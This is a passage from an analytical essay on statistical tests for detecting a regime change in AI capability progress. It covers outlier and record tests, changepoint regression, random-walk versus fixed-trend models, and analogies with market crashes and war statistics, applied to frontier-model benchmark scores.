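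The largest outlier in each of the three American contracts came on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In each of the five European contracts, it came on 7 July 2005, the day of the London bombings. A flash crash fits the idea of a market amplifying its own movements, whereas the bombings were an external shock. Johansen's *Origin of Crashes in 3 US stock markets* uses "shock" for outliers with an external trigger. The statistical test alone cannot distinguish the two kinds, so Wheatley and Sornette classify only some of their outliers as dragon-kings.

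An earlier study by Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette had also reported outliers among such drawdowns, using a modified dragon-king test. Wheatley and Sornette found that this test assumed the wrong probability distribution for its statistic, which makes its p-values unreliable, so they revisited the question with a different test. They still found outliers in most of the contracts, but the mistake shows how easily a specialised test can go wrong, even when the people who developed it are using it.

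### Testing whether the tail itself changed

An analyst can find out whether extreme returns have become more common by testing whether the tail index has changed. *Structural Change Tests in Tail Behaviour and the Asian Crisis* (Quintos, Fan and Phillips, 2001) develops such tests for breaks at an unknown date and applies them to daily stock returns from Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. All three countries had tied their currencies to the dollar until they let them float in July 1997.

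The tests compare Hill estimates from different parts of the record:

- The recursive test starts with the earliest returns, adds later ones step by step, and compares each estimate with that of the full sample.
- The rolling test makes the same comparison with a window of fixed length that moves through the record.
- The sequential test compares the estimate before each possible break date with the estimate after it.

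The recursive test can detect a tail getting heavier but not one getting thinner. The Hill estimator uses only the largest values, so extreme returns from an early turbulent period stay in the calculation even after the market calms. All three tests are also sensitive to how much of the sample counts as the tail. Analysts often use the top tenth, but Quintos and colleagues prove that if the tail sample is too large, the tests will always report a break in the limit, even when nothing has changed.

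Their data ran from January 1995 to October 1998, or at most 990 trading days per country. If the top tenth counts as the tail, that leaves about 65 tail observations before July 1997 and 34 after. Even with a known break date and independent returns, comparing Hill estimates from samples this small would detect a fall in the tail index from 3 to 2 only about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take roughly 100 tail observations, or 1,000 trading days, on each side of the break.

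Other applications have given mixed results. *Circuit Breakers and the Tail Index of Equity Returns* reports strong evidence that the tail of American share returns became heavier around the time large-scale computerised trading began in the 1980s. *Developed and emerging equity market tail risk* finds only weak evidence of breaks in a range of stock markets. It also finds that the correct cut-off for the test depends strongly on the distribution of the returns, and recommends estimating the cut-off by resampling the data.

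### Forecasting crashes

If large crashes have a mechanism of their own, there may be warning signs before they happen. Sornette and his colleagues look for these with the log-periodic power law model, which describes the price p during a bubble as

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ).

Here t_c is the most likely end of the bubble, and the other six constants come from fitting the curve to past prices. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the price rises faster and faster as t_c approaches. The cosine adds oscillations that get shorter. With ω at 6.3, a cycle that begins 100 days before t_c ends 37 days before it, and the next ends 14 days before.

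The model has had some success. Sornette and Ouillon cite the collapse in the oil price that began in July 2008, which Sornette and co-authors had forecast that June. The model has also had clear failures. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that American shares would fall steeply from 2003 into 2004, but the S&P 500 rose strongly.

Critics doubt that the pattern is real. A curve with seven adjustable constants can fit many rising price series, and most published examples were fitted after the crash had happened. George Chang and James Feigenbaum (2006) compared the model with a simpler one without oscillations, using share prices before the 1987 crash. The simpler model did better when judged on prices alone, and the data contained almost no information about the frequency of the oscillations. David Brée and Nathan Joseph (2013) fitted the model to the run-up to eleven crashes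 in Hong Kong. Only seven of the fits had constants within the ranges Johansen and Sornette had given.

Li Lin, Ruo-En Ren and Sornette replied that Chang and Feigenbaum had let deviations from the curve accumulate indefinitely. In their own version, the price tends to return to the curve, and the same kind of comparison strongly favoured the model. This version raised false alarms in only 0.2 percent of series simulated with a GARCH model. It also identified the bubbles that ended in 1987, 1997, 1998 and 2000, though these were all known cases.

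Proponents also stress that t_c is only the most likely time for a bubble to end, and that it may end without a crash. This makes any single forecast hard to refute, so judging the method fairly requires a complete list of forecasts made in advance. Sornette's group began to address this in 2009 by publishing encrypted forecasts and revealing them later, so that nobody could quietly omit the failures.

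### What carries over to twenty model releases

The choice of unit matters at least as much for AI models as for markets. Suppose an analyst adds together consecutive ECI jumps above the mean of 2.13 points, as a drawdown adds together consecutive losses. The jumps of o1-mini and o1 then become a single advance of 12.67 points, and the next largest advance is 5.49 points. The p-value of the dragon-king test under an exponential tail falls from 0.76 to 0.05.

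That low p-value is misleading because sums of consecutive jumps do not follow an exponential distribution, even if the individual jumps do. Shuffling solves this problem, as it did for drawdowns. Putting the 17 jumps in random order and combining them by the same rule produces an advance of at least 12.67 points in about 26 percent of orderings. The run of two large jumps is therefore not unusual, given their sizes.

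A test for a change in the tail index is of little use with so few releases. With ten jumps before a known break and ten after, all within the Pareto tail, one estimate of the index would have to be about 2.5 times the other to give a p-value below 0.05. The estimated index would have to fall from 3 to 1.2, for example. At the recent rate of about seven record-setting models a year, collecting 100 jumps on each side of a break would take 28 years.

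Market researchers can also repeat a test on many indices, but these repetitions are not fully independent. The London bombings produced the largest outlier in five of the eight futures contracts. Similarly, a new AI model that sets records on ten benchmarks adds only one observation to the series, because it is a single release.

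## What a record-breaking jump shows

The results of the outlier tests depended on the assumed shape of the tail. An analyst can avoid that problem by ignoring the jumps' exact sizes and checking only whether each one is a record, meaning larger than every jump before it.

### The chance of a record

Suppose twelve jumps come from an unchanged process. The largest is equally likely to be in any of the twelve positions, so it comes last with probability 1/12. In general, the nth jump is a record with probability 1/n. This requires only that every ordering of the jumps is equally likely and that no two are equal. The probability doesn't depend on the tail index, so a record is just as likely under a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean as under an exponential.

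Records are also independent of one another. Whether the twelfth jump beats the first eleven has nothing to do with the order of those eleven, so the probabilities multiply. The eleventh and twelfth jumps are both records with probability 1/11 × 1/12 = 1/132. The expected number of records among n jumps, counting the first, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

This sum grows slowly. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) gives an expected 3.60 records for 20 observations, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and only 5.19 for 100. Glick compared the theory with 65 years of rain and snow in Vancouver, treating each calendar month as a separate series and counting record highs and lows forwards and backwards in time. The average was 4.77 records per series, and the formula gives 4.76.

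The p-value of a record at the nth jump is 1/n, so a single record cannot reach the 5 percent level before the twentieth jump. The size of the record does not affect its p-value. If the 10-point jump in the earlier ten-jump example came last, its p-value would be 0.1, the same as for any other final jump larger than the second-largest jump of 3.4 points.

A record is also weaker evidence of change than it may seem. Suppose the process changes after ten jumps, so that every later jump is twice as large as it would have been. The next jump then has a 27 percent chance of being a record if jump sizes follow an exponential distribution, and a 26 percent chance if they follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5. Without the change, the chance is 9 percent. The change therefore makes a record about three times as likely, but the next jump still usually isn't one.

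If jump sizes double after twenty jumps, the chance that the next jump sets a record is 19 percent for the exponential distribution and 13 percent for the Pareto, compared with 5 percent if nothing changes. The tail index α therefore affects the test's power but not its false-alarm rate. Doubling every jump from a Pareto distribution multiplies the chance of a record by at most 2^α, which is small when the tail is heavy.

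### Record jumps in the ECI table

Only the first five of the 17 ECI jumps are records, at 0.32, 1.10, 1.19, 1.20 and 6.64 points. An unchanged process produces 3.4 records in 17 jumps on average, and at least five about 21 percent of the time.

Five jumps in ascending order are more striking, since only one ordering in 120 is ascending. But the middle three differ by at most a tenth of a point, far less than the measurement error. If we treat them as tied, we know only that the smallest jump came first and the largest fifth, which has a probability of 1/20 in a random ordering. Rounding the jumps to whole points reduces the number of records from five to three. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) describes the same difficulty with American temperatures recorded in whole degrees Fahrenheit, where rounding changed the number of records enough that it could hide an effect of global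 warming.

When o1-mini appeared, its jump was the largest of five, with a p-value of 0.2. The next jump, o1's, was slightly smaller, so it wasn't a record. Still, the two largest of the first six jumps were the last two, which happens in one ordering out of 15.

None of the next twelve jumps beat o1-mini's. If the process hadn't changed, the chance of that would be 5/17, or 29 percent, because it requires the largest of all 17 jumps to be among the first five. It is normal for a record to last this long. In *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, Majumdar and Ziff (2008) found that the longest-standing record in a long series of independent draws lasts, on average, for 62 percent of the series. The first jump after the end of the table was the eighteenth. An unchanged process would have a 1 in 18 chance, or 5.6 percent, of setting a record on that jump, so that jump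 alone could not have reached the 5 percent level, however large it was.

The waits between frontier models can be more informative than the jumps. GPT-4 led for almost a year, which is the longest of the 17 waits in the table and also the first. If the pace of new records never changed, the probability that the longest wait would come first is 1/17, or 6 percent. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted only a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. If waits are exponential, the dragon-king test gives GPT-4's lead a p-value of 0.02. Both results suggest that new leaders now arrive faster than in 2023, though growing competition for first place could explain that.

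### Records in a rising series

The 1/n rule applies to jumps, not to the scores themselves. All 18 models in the ECI table set a record score, because the table includes only models that did. If scores were independent draws from one distribution, the chance of 18 records in a row would be one in 6.4 quadrillion. That rules out only the idea that AI was making no progress.

Including the models that set no record does not solve the problem. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities rise roughly in a straight line over time, and a rising series keeps producing records. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, calculate how many. If the observations scatter around a line that rises by c per step, and the scatter follows a standard Gumbel distribution (roughly bell-shaped, with an exponential upper tail), the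 nth observation is a record with probability

(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc)).

With a trend of c = 0.1, or 8 percent of the standard deviation, the twentieth observation has an 11 percent chance of being a record, compared with 5 percent without a trend. For the hundredth observation, the chance is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. A trend too slight to notice in twenty observations can therefore more than double the chance of a record. Heavy tails weaken this effect, and Franke and colleagues find that with a tail index below 1, the trend eventually makes no difference to the record rate.

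The theory also fails when each value is the previous one plus a random change. In a random walk with no trend, Majumdar and Ziff find that the number of records grows with the square root of the length of the series. By their formula, 20 observations contain 5.0 records on average, compared with 3.6 for independent draws, and 100 contain 11.3 instead of 5.2. If the sizes of AI jumps drifted up and down in this way, perhaps because companies' budgets did, an analyst using the 1/n rule would raise too many false alarms.

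Wergen describes a test for heavy tails in which the analyst shuffles the data, adds a small artificial trend, and checks whether a record in one step makes a record in the next step more or less likely. A record tends to make another more likely if the tail is heavier than exponential, and less likely if it is thinner. By averaging over many shuffles, Franke and colleagues detected heavy tails in fewer than 64 observations, though when Wergen wrote, nobody had compared the method thoroughly with standard ones.

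### Watching many benchmarks

Someone who follows enough benchmarks will nearly always find a record jump on one of them. If 20 independent benchmarks have each reached their twelfth jump, the chance that at least one of those jumps is a record is

1 − (11/12)^20 = 0.82.

There are plenty of benchmarks to choose from. In two months in mid-2026, Epoch AI added 22 to those it tracks.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of series. With 20 series, a cut-off of 5 percent becomes 0.25 percent. The table shows the earliest jump at which a pattern of records can pass the corrected cut-off.

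| Series watched | One record | Two records in a row | Three records in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20th jump | 5th | 4th |
| 5 | 100th | 11th | 6th |
| 20 | 400th | 21st | 9th |

With 20 series, a single record would need a history of 400 jumps to count as significant, and no AI benchmark will last that long, though several records in a row can be significant. The correction for testing many series is stricter than necessary if the benchmarks tend to move together, but records that one model sets on several benchmarks still count as only one.

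Watching a single series for a long time creates the same problem. An analyst might wait until the twentieth jump and then raise an alarm at every new record. Each jump has at most a 5 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, but the chance of at least one from the twentieth jump through the fortieth is 1 − 19/40, or 52.5 percent.

When a record makes the news, it is hard to know how many statistics were checked before it was found. There are many monthly statistics about software, and some of them are always at a record high. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organisations had disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find vulnerabilities on its own, so this statistic was a natural one to choose in advance,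 and a lucky search through many statistics is a poor explanation for the record.

The surge's implications for the pace of AI progress are less clear. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release, so the June figure may include a backlog. One model that is good at finding bugs could also cause a surge like this even if its successors improved at the old rate.

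### Formal tests and their power

In 1954, the statisticians F. G. Foster and Alan Stuart used record counts to test whether a series is random. According to Glick, they observed that record annual rainfalls at Oxford were much rarer than record performances in British athletics, where training had improved over the decades. One of their statistics is the number of record highs minus the number of record lows, leaving out the first observation. Its average is zero for a random series and positive if values tend to rise.

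After the first jump, the ECI series has four record highs and one record low, GPT-5 Pro's 0.29 points. The difference of 3 is about 1.4 standard deviations above zero. Foster and Stuart also counted records backwards from the latest observation. If jumps were growing, the backward series should have few highs and many lows, but it has three highs and one low, a difference of 2. Subtracting this from the forward difference leaves 1, which is no evidence that jumps have become larger.

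*Record tests to detect non-stationarity in the tails* (Cebrián, Castillo-Mateo and Asín, 2021) describes more powerful tests, developed for climate research. They give late records more weight, because those are rarer, and combine record highs and lows counted both forward and backward through the series. In simulations with normally distributed scatter and a trend of 0.05 standard deviations per observation, the combined tests detected the trend more than 80 percent of the time in one series of 50 observations, or in four independent series of 25. With a trend of 0.01, they needed 20 independent series of 50 to do as well.

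Temperature records can be split into that many series, but AI releases cannot. Cebrián and colleagues split 80 years of daily temperatures in Madrid into 365 series, one for each day of the year, and kept 58 that were not significantly correlated. The tests detected a change in the extremes, with p-values below one in a million.

These simulations used gradual trends, but a regime change may be sudden. Castillo-Mateo (2021), in *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records*, looks for the date when the rate of new records changed. In a series of 100 observations with a trend starting halfway, his tests reached 85 percent power only when the trend was 0.10 standard deviations per observation, or five standard deviations by the end. Preliminary simulations suggested that the tests perform poorly when the average shifts in a single step.

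A sudden shift raises the record rate only briefly. If exponential jumps double in size after the tenth, the eleventh is a record 27 percent of the time, but by the twentieth the chance is down to 9 percent because the larger jumps have already set a higher record. Over all 20 jumps, the doubling raises the expected number of records from 3.6 to 4.5. Significance at the 5 percent level requires seven records, so a test that counts records would detect the doubling only about one time in ten.

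Record tests also tend to date a change too late. For Madrid's annual maximum temperatures, Castillo-Mateo's tests placed the change in 1990, while a standard test based on the ranks of all the values placed it in 1977.

### Progress as a series of records

In some economic models, technological progress is a series of records. In a model Samuel Kortum proposed in 1997, researchers draw ideas of random quality, and productivity depends only on the best idea found so far. The nth draw has a 1/n chance of being an improvement, so advances become rarer if researchers make the same number of draws every year.

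The chance that the best idea so far came from the past year is that year's share of all ideas so far. If research effort doubles every year, that chance stays at about half, however the quality of ideas is distributed. Wergen describes a similar result for sport, published by Mark Yang in 1975, that new records come at a constant rate if the number of athletes grows exponentially.

If frontier models were independent draws from a fixed pool of ideas, the expected number of new records as the total number of draws grew from N to N′ would be about ln(N′/N). This allows a rough check. Seven record-setting models a year, the recent rate on the ECI, would require the total to grow about 1,100-fold (e^7) every year. Research effort grows far more slowly. Training compute, for example, has grown about fivefold a year according to Globaia. Frontier models therefore cannot be independent draws from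 a fixed pool, as expected, since developers build on earlier models.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones lets the pool of possible ideas grow. Ideas are recipes that combine ingredients, and each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so a 1,100-fold increase takes about ten new ingredients. In Kortum's model, exponential growth in research produces exponential growth in productivity only if ideas follow a Pareto distribution. Jones shows that growth in the number of combinations can produce the same result when the distribution has a much thinner tail.

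While the process stays the same, the shape of the tail determines whether jumps grow, shrink or stay the same size on average. If the quality of ideas is exponentially distributed, a new record beats the old one by the same amount on average, however high the old record was. The jumps then all come from the same distribution, as the 1/n rule requires. If the tail is thinner, the jumps shrink over time. If it is Pareto, each record is a random multiple of the last, so the jumps tend to grow.

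With a Pareto tail index of 1, each jump is larger than the one before it 69 percent of the time, compared with half the time in the exponential case, so "the biggest jump yet" is routine and not a sign of a regime change. Taking logarithms turns the Pareto case into the exponential one, which is another reason to test for record jumps on a roughly logarithmic scale such as the ECI.

Even on that scale, the size of a jump depends on how much research goes into each release. If the quality of ideas is exponentially distributed, the expected gain is proportional to ln(N′/N), where N and N′ are the total numbers of ideas drawn before and after. A developer who waits until the total has tripled gains 58 percent more per release, on average, than one who releases a model when it has doubled, even though both draw ideas from the same distribution.

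## Using later models to tell a one-off from a lasting change

Outlier and record tests use only the data available on the day of a jump, but each later release adds evidence for or against a regime change. How many releases an analyst needs depends mostly on whether scores scatter around a fixed trend line or each new score builds on the previous model's actual score.

### What can follow a jump

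Statisticians classify sudden disturbances in a time series by what happens afterwards. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, distinguish four types. An additive outlier affects a single observation. A level shift moves all later observations by the same amount. A temporary change fades by a constant factor at each step, and they suggest a factor of 0.7. An innovational outlier is an unusually large shock to the process itself, and it affects later observations in the same way as an ordinary shock. Their list omits slope changes, the type that matters most to a forecaster.

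Suppose the frontier has been rising by 15 points a year, with a release every two months, and a new model scores 6 points above the trend. Ignoring noise, this model and the next three would have the following trend surpluses.

| Pattern | This model | Next | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated outlier | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change | 6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Level shift | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
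| Level shift and doubled slope | 6 | 8.5 | 11 | 13.5 |

The first column is the same in every row. Chen and Liu show that, in general, the estimated effect at the last observation of a series is identical for all four of their types, so the type cannot be determined from the data. One more model would help to distinguish an isolated outlier from a level shift, but would barely help to distinguish a level shift from a doubled slope.

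### Fitting two lines

The simplest way to look for a change is a two-piece regression. The analyst picks a breakpoint, fits one line to the scores of the models before it and another to the scores of those after it, and adds up the squared distances between the scores and the lines. The analyst repeats this for every possible breakpoint and keeps the one with the smallest sum.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the second line has to earn its place. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), picks the fit with the smallest value of

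n · ln(RSS/n) + p · ln(n),

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared distances and p is the number of constants the analyst has estimated. One line has two constants, its slope and its height. Two lines have four, and the breakpoint makes five.

For the 18 frontier models in the ECI table, the best breakpoint falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, in the summer of 2024.

| Models included | Fit | Points a year before | Points a year after | RSS | BIC |
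|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | One line | 13.6 | 13.6 | 166.7 | 45.8 |
| All 18 | Two lines | 2.3 | 14.2 | 19.3 | 15.7 |
| Without GPT-4 | One line | 15.8 | 15.8 | 30.9 | 15.8 |
| Without GPT-4 | Two lines | 11.5 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 11.7 |

With all 18 models, the BIC strongly favours a break, and the slope ratio (the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it) is about 6. Without GPT-4, the ratio is only 1.2. GPT-4 came out almost a year before the next model in the table and scored nearly as high, so it makes the first line almost flat. Without GPT-4, the BIC still mildly favours two lines, but mainly because o1-mini and its successors are a few points higher, which is a level shift. The four models that remain before the break cover less than four months, too short a period to measure a slope well.

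GPT-4's score is valid and belongs in the analysis, and the frontier did stall for a year. But a slope ratio that falls from 6 to 1.2 when one model is removed is a poor basis for a forecast. The ratio also depends on the choice of breakpoint, which is why Anthropic gave a range for the ratio on its own index.

The result also depends on whether the two lines must meet. If they must, a sudden step upwards can only appear as a steeper slope, and the bend has to come earlier. For the 18 models, requiring the lines to meet moves the best breakpoint from the summer of 2024 to February 2024 or earlier.

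Searching for the breakpoint also makes false alarms more common. A slope change of about two standard errors is significant at the 5 percent level if the breakpoint is known in advance. According to tables the econometrician Donald Andrews published in 1993, the change has to be about three standard errors if the analyst has searched most of a long series for the best breakpoint.

### Ignoring a lone outlier

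Least squares handles outliers badly because it squares the distances, so one extreme model can justify a breakpoint on its own. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, prove that the same happens with milder measures, such as the absolute distance, if the outlier is extreme enough. They fix this by capping how much any one observation can add to the total being minimized. An observation at distance d from the current level adds d² if d is below a limit K, and K² otherwise. Each breakpoint adds a penalty β.

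Suppose AI models' trend surpluses scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Let K be 4, so that no model can add more than 16 to the total loss, and let β be 50. A model then arrives with a surplus of 8. Treating it as an outlier adds 16 to the loss and declaring a new level adds 50, so the method treats it as an outlier. If the next models also score about 8 points above the trend, the loss from treating them all as outliers rises to 32, 48 and 64. By the fourth model, declaring a new level adds only about 62, made up of the penalty of 50 and about 12 from ordinary scatter, so the method declares a new level.

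In general, the method never declares a segment of β/K² observations or fewer, so the analyst can choose in advance how many models must agree before a change counts. Agreement matters because a few high scores that differ widely from one another do not fit a new level well. Fearnhead and Rigaill point out that some older robust tests treat a group of scattered outliers much like a real shift.

Ignoring outliers this way delays the detection of real changes. Fearnhead and Rigaill tested the method on measurements from a probe lowered down a borehole, where the rock changes abruptly and the instrument sometimes fails. They set K at two standard deviations and β at 70 times the variance, which rules out segments shorter than 18 observations. The method did not flag the instrument failures as changes, but it took 21 to 27 observations to detect most changes in the rock and 40 to detect the last.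 At the recent rate of about seven record-setting models a year, even 21 observations would take three years.

The method's standard settings cause the opposite problem in short series. With K at three standard deviations, the cap is 9 times the variance, while the penalty for a series of 20 is only about 6 times the variance, so one extreme model at the end would be enough for the method to declare a change. Because the method looks for changes in level, it may also report several steps in a row after a change in slope, when the surpluses keep growing and never settle at a new level.

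### A fixed trend or a random walk

All of these methods assume that the scores scatter independently around a line or a level. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare this assumption with a rival one. In the fixed-trend model, the score at time t is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

where μ is the slope and e(t) is noise that affects only that one observation. In the rival model, a random walk with drift, each score builds on the last:

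y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here the noise n(t) stays in the series for good, because every later score starts from the one it affected.

If progress follows a fixed trend, scores return to the trend line after a large one-off jump, so it is evidence of a regime change if later models stay above that line. Under a random walk, a large jump causes a level shift even though the process has not changed (Chen and Liu call this an innovational outlier). Evidence of a regime change would then have to come from later jumps being larger or more frequent.

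Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by making forecasts from past dates using only the data up to then. On average, the random walk forecast more accurately than the fixed trend, especially over short periods. They had to pool the technologies to find this because a typical series had only 15 or 20 observations, too few for the usual tests of whether shocks are permanent.

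The correlation between neighbouring ECI jumps should be about −0.5 under a fixed trend, because a high score makes one jump larger and the next one smaller. Under a random walk it should be zero. The correlation is 0.23 for all 17 jumps, which favours a random walk, but −0.54 for the 11 jumps after o1, which favours a fixed trend. A fixed trend with one break in it can easily look like a random walk, because the models after the break never return to the old line. With a standard error of about 0.3 for the shorter series, neither correlation is conclusive, and counting only record-setting models distorts both.

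Two-piece regression is unreliable if progress is a random walk. Suppose 20 equally spaced models come from a random walk with constant drift, and an analyst fits separate lines to the first ten and the last ten. The two slopes will usually differ because a random walk wanders. Ordinary regression software treats the deviations from each line as independent, so it understates the uncertainty in the slopes by a factor of about 3.6. It will report a significant change at the 5 percent level more than half the time, even though the analyst fixed the breakpoint in advance.

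The same correction weakens the break in the 18 frontier models. With GPT-4 included, the slope rises by 11.9 points a year, which is 9 times the standard error of 1.3 under a fixed trend. We can repeat the calculation for a random walk, in which noise accumulates over time. Excluding o1-mini's own jump, the frontier rose by 3.0 points a year before that model and 14.9 after it. The difference is again 11.9, but the standard error is now 5.0, so the rise is only 2.4 standard errors. That would be significant if the breakpoint had been known in advance, but not if it was chosen by searching.

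### How many releases it takes

An analyst can work out beforehand how soon a real change would show. Suppose the slope rises from 15 to 30 points a year, a new model appears every two months, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points (the 17 ECI jumps have a standard deviation of 1.8). The analyst fits the new line only to the new models, to allow for a level shift as well as the change in slope.

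Under a fixed trend, the standard error of the new slope is

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where σ is the noise, tᵢ are the release dates in years and t̄ is their average. For three releases the sum is 2/36, which gives a standard error of 8.5 points a year. Under a random walk, the best estimate of the slope uses only the first and last new models, since the gains in between add up to the same total. With n releases spaced h years apart, its standard error is σ / (h√(n − 1)).

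The table gives the power of a two-sided test at the 5 percent level to detect the change, assuming the analyst knows the old slope, the noise and the breakpoint.

| New releases | Standard error, fixed trend | Power | Standard error, random walk | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 42% | 8.5 | 42% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 80% | 6.9 | 58% |
| 6 | 2.9 | over 99% | 5.4 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.9 | over 99% | 4.5 | 91% |

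With three releases, even a doubling of the slope will probably go unnoticed. Six releases, which span ten months, are almost certain to reveal it if the underlying trend is fixed, but under a random walk the chance of detection reaches 80 percent only at the sixth release.

Power is lower in practice. If the analyst has searched for the breakpoint and needs three standard errors instead of two, power falls to about 42 percent with four releases under the fixed trend and with six under the random walk. The old slope is also uncertain. If it is estimated from eleven earlier models at the same spacing, its uncertainty hardly matters under a fixed trend, but under a random walk the analyst needs about eleven new releases instead of six to reach 80 percent power, even with a known breakpoint. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tended to follow good years in the technologies they studied.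 A correlation as strong as the one that best matched their forecast errors would raise the random-walk standard errors by up to 38 percent.

More frequent releases add information if progress follows a fixed trend, because each model is a new measurement of the trend line. But if progress is a random walk whose noise accumulates with time, splitting a year's progress into twelve releases rather than six leaves the standard error for that year unchanged.

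After a surprisingly large jump, a level shift is one of the main explanations under consideration, so the analyst can't assume there wasn't one. That assumption would save time, because the new line would have to start from a known point on the old one, and two releases would then measure its slope as precisely as four do in the table.

### How long a peace has to last

The same reasoning appears in the debate over whether the "long peace" since 1945, in which few large wars between states have begun, reflects a lasting change or a lucky run. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Their death tolls have an extremely heavy tail, with a tail index of 0.53, and the gaps between them look as they would if wars began at a constant rate.

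Clauset called a war large if at least 26,625 people died in battle, which puts it in the top quarter of wars by deaths. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To see whether an unchanged process could produce this pattern, he simulated many histories, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the 95 real sizes. In 62 percent of the simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years had five or fewer large wars.

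That percentage is high partly because the quiet stretch could come anywhere in the record. Over the whole period, a large war began every 7.5 years on average, so we would expect about 8.5 in 64 years. At a constant rate, a 64-year period chosen in advance would have five or fewer about 15 percent of the time, so even then the evidence of a change is weak.

Clauset then calculated how long the peace would have to last to be convincing. He extended the simulated histories into the future at the old rate and the real record at the post-war rate, until 95 percent of the simulations had more large wars than the extended record. This took about another 100 years, or 100 to 140 years according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. Clauset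 accepts that the process may have changed after 1945, but argues that the change can't have been dramatic.

In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) searched similar data for breakpoints without assuming any particular distribution. They found one around 1910 and another around 1950, on either side of the world wars. Clauset's simulations draw from the whole record, in which violent and peaceful decades partly cancel out, whereas a search for breakpoints can treat them as separate periods.

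Fagan and colleagues also show how easily such a search can go wrong with heavy tails. They generated series of 600 values in which the tail index changed from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through. Most standard methods did not report exactly one change, and the usual penalties, including the BIC, often led to too many reported changes. Even with the best method, only about a third of the reported changes were within eight observations of the true one.

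The result also depends on how one measures a war. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little evidence of a change in the number of battle deaths, but finds a change after the Second World War when deaths are divided by world population. Clauset objects that dividing by population nearly always makes violence appear to decline, because population has grown so much.

It takes a century to judge whether large wars have become more or less frequent, because they are rare and the analysis only counts them. Counting large jumps in AI capability would also be slow. Two of the 17 ECI jumps exceeded 6 points, or one in every 8.5 releases. If that rate doubled, it would take about 35 releases, or five years at the recent pace, before the typical count was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Measuring the slope is much faster because it uses every score.

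### The acceleration of 2024

The best-documented change of pace in AI came in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Few people noticed at the time. Todd remarks in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in early 2024 people were saying that training on ever more text had hit a wall.

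The older rate of 8 points a year depends on scores from before GPT-4, which are very imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, Google's GLaM, from December 2021, scores 109, with an interval from 89 to 116. From GLaM to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the frontier rose 7.9 points a year. If GLaM's true score were at the top of its interval, the rate would be 4.7, and if it were at the bottom, the rate would be 16.9 and there would have been no acceleration. Errors in old scores are probably correlated, so the rate is unlikely to be that far off, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain than "8 to 15" suggests.

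In April 2026, Epoch AI made a more thorough comparison by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves included a single straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that steepen over time.

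Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted later models rather than how well it fitted past ones. It fitted every curve to the earliest models, measured the errors on models released over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated. To find fragile results, it removed observations one at a time and checked whether a different curve predicted best. It also ran the comparison on daily values of the frontier, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

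Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. For all three, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with a one-off gain for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. This is a level shift combined with a slope change. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or has been speeding up continuously.

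WeirdML was the exception, with one straight line fitting best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break. The other three measures are mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

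The split between reasoning models and others was also chosen in hindsight, since nobody would have proposed it before reasoning models existed. Epoch notes that developers changed several things within a few months, including how much computation models use to answer a question. The separate lines describe the period well, but comparing them can't show which change caused the difference between them.

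A forecaster who trusted the fixed trend could have detected the change fairly early. By April 2025, four reasoning models had set records, with a slope of 15.6 points a year. With noise of 2 points, the standard error of that slope was 4.2, so it was already about three standard errors above the earlier frontier models' slope of 2.3. A forecaster who regarded GPT-4 as an early outlier, and took 11.5 as the old slope, would not have detected an acceleration.

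### Could the speed-up be temporary?

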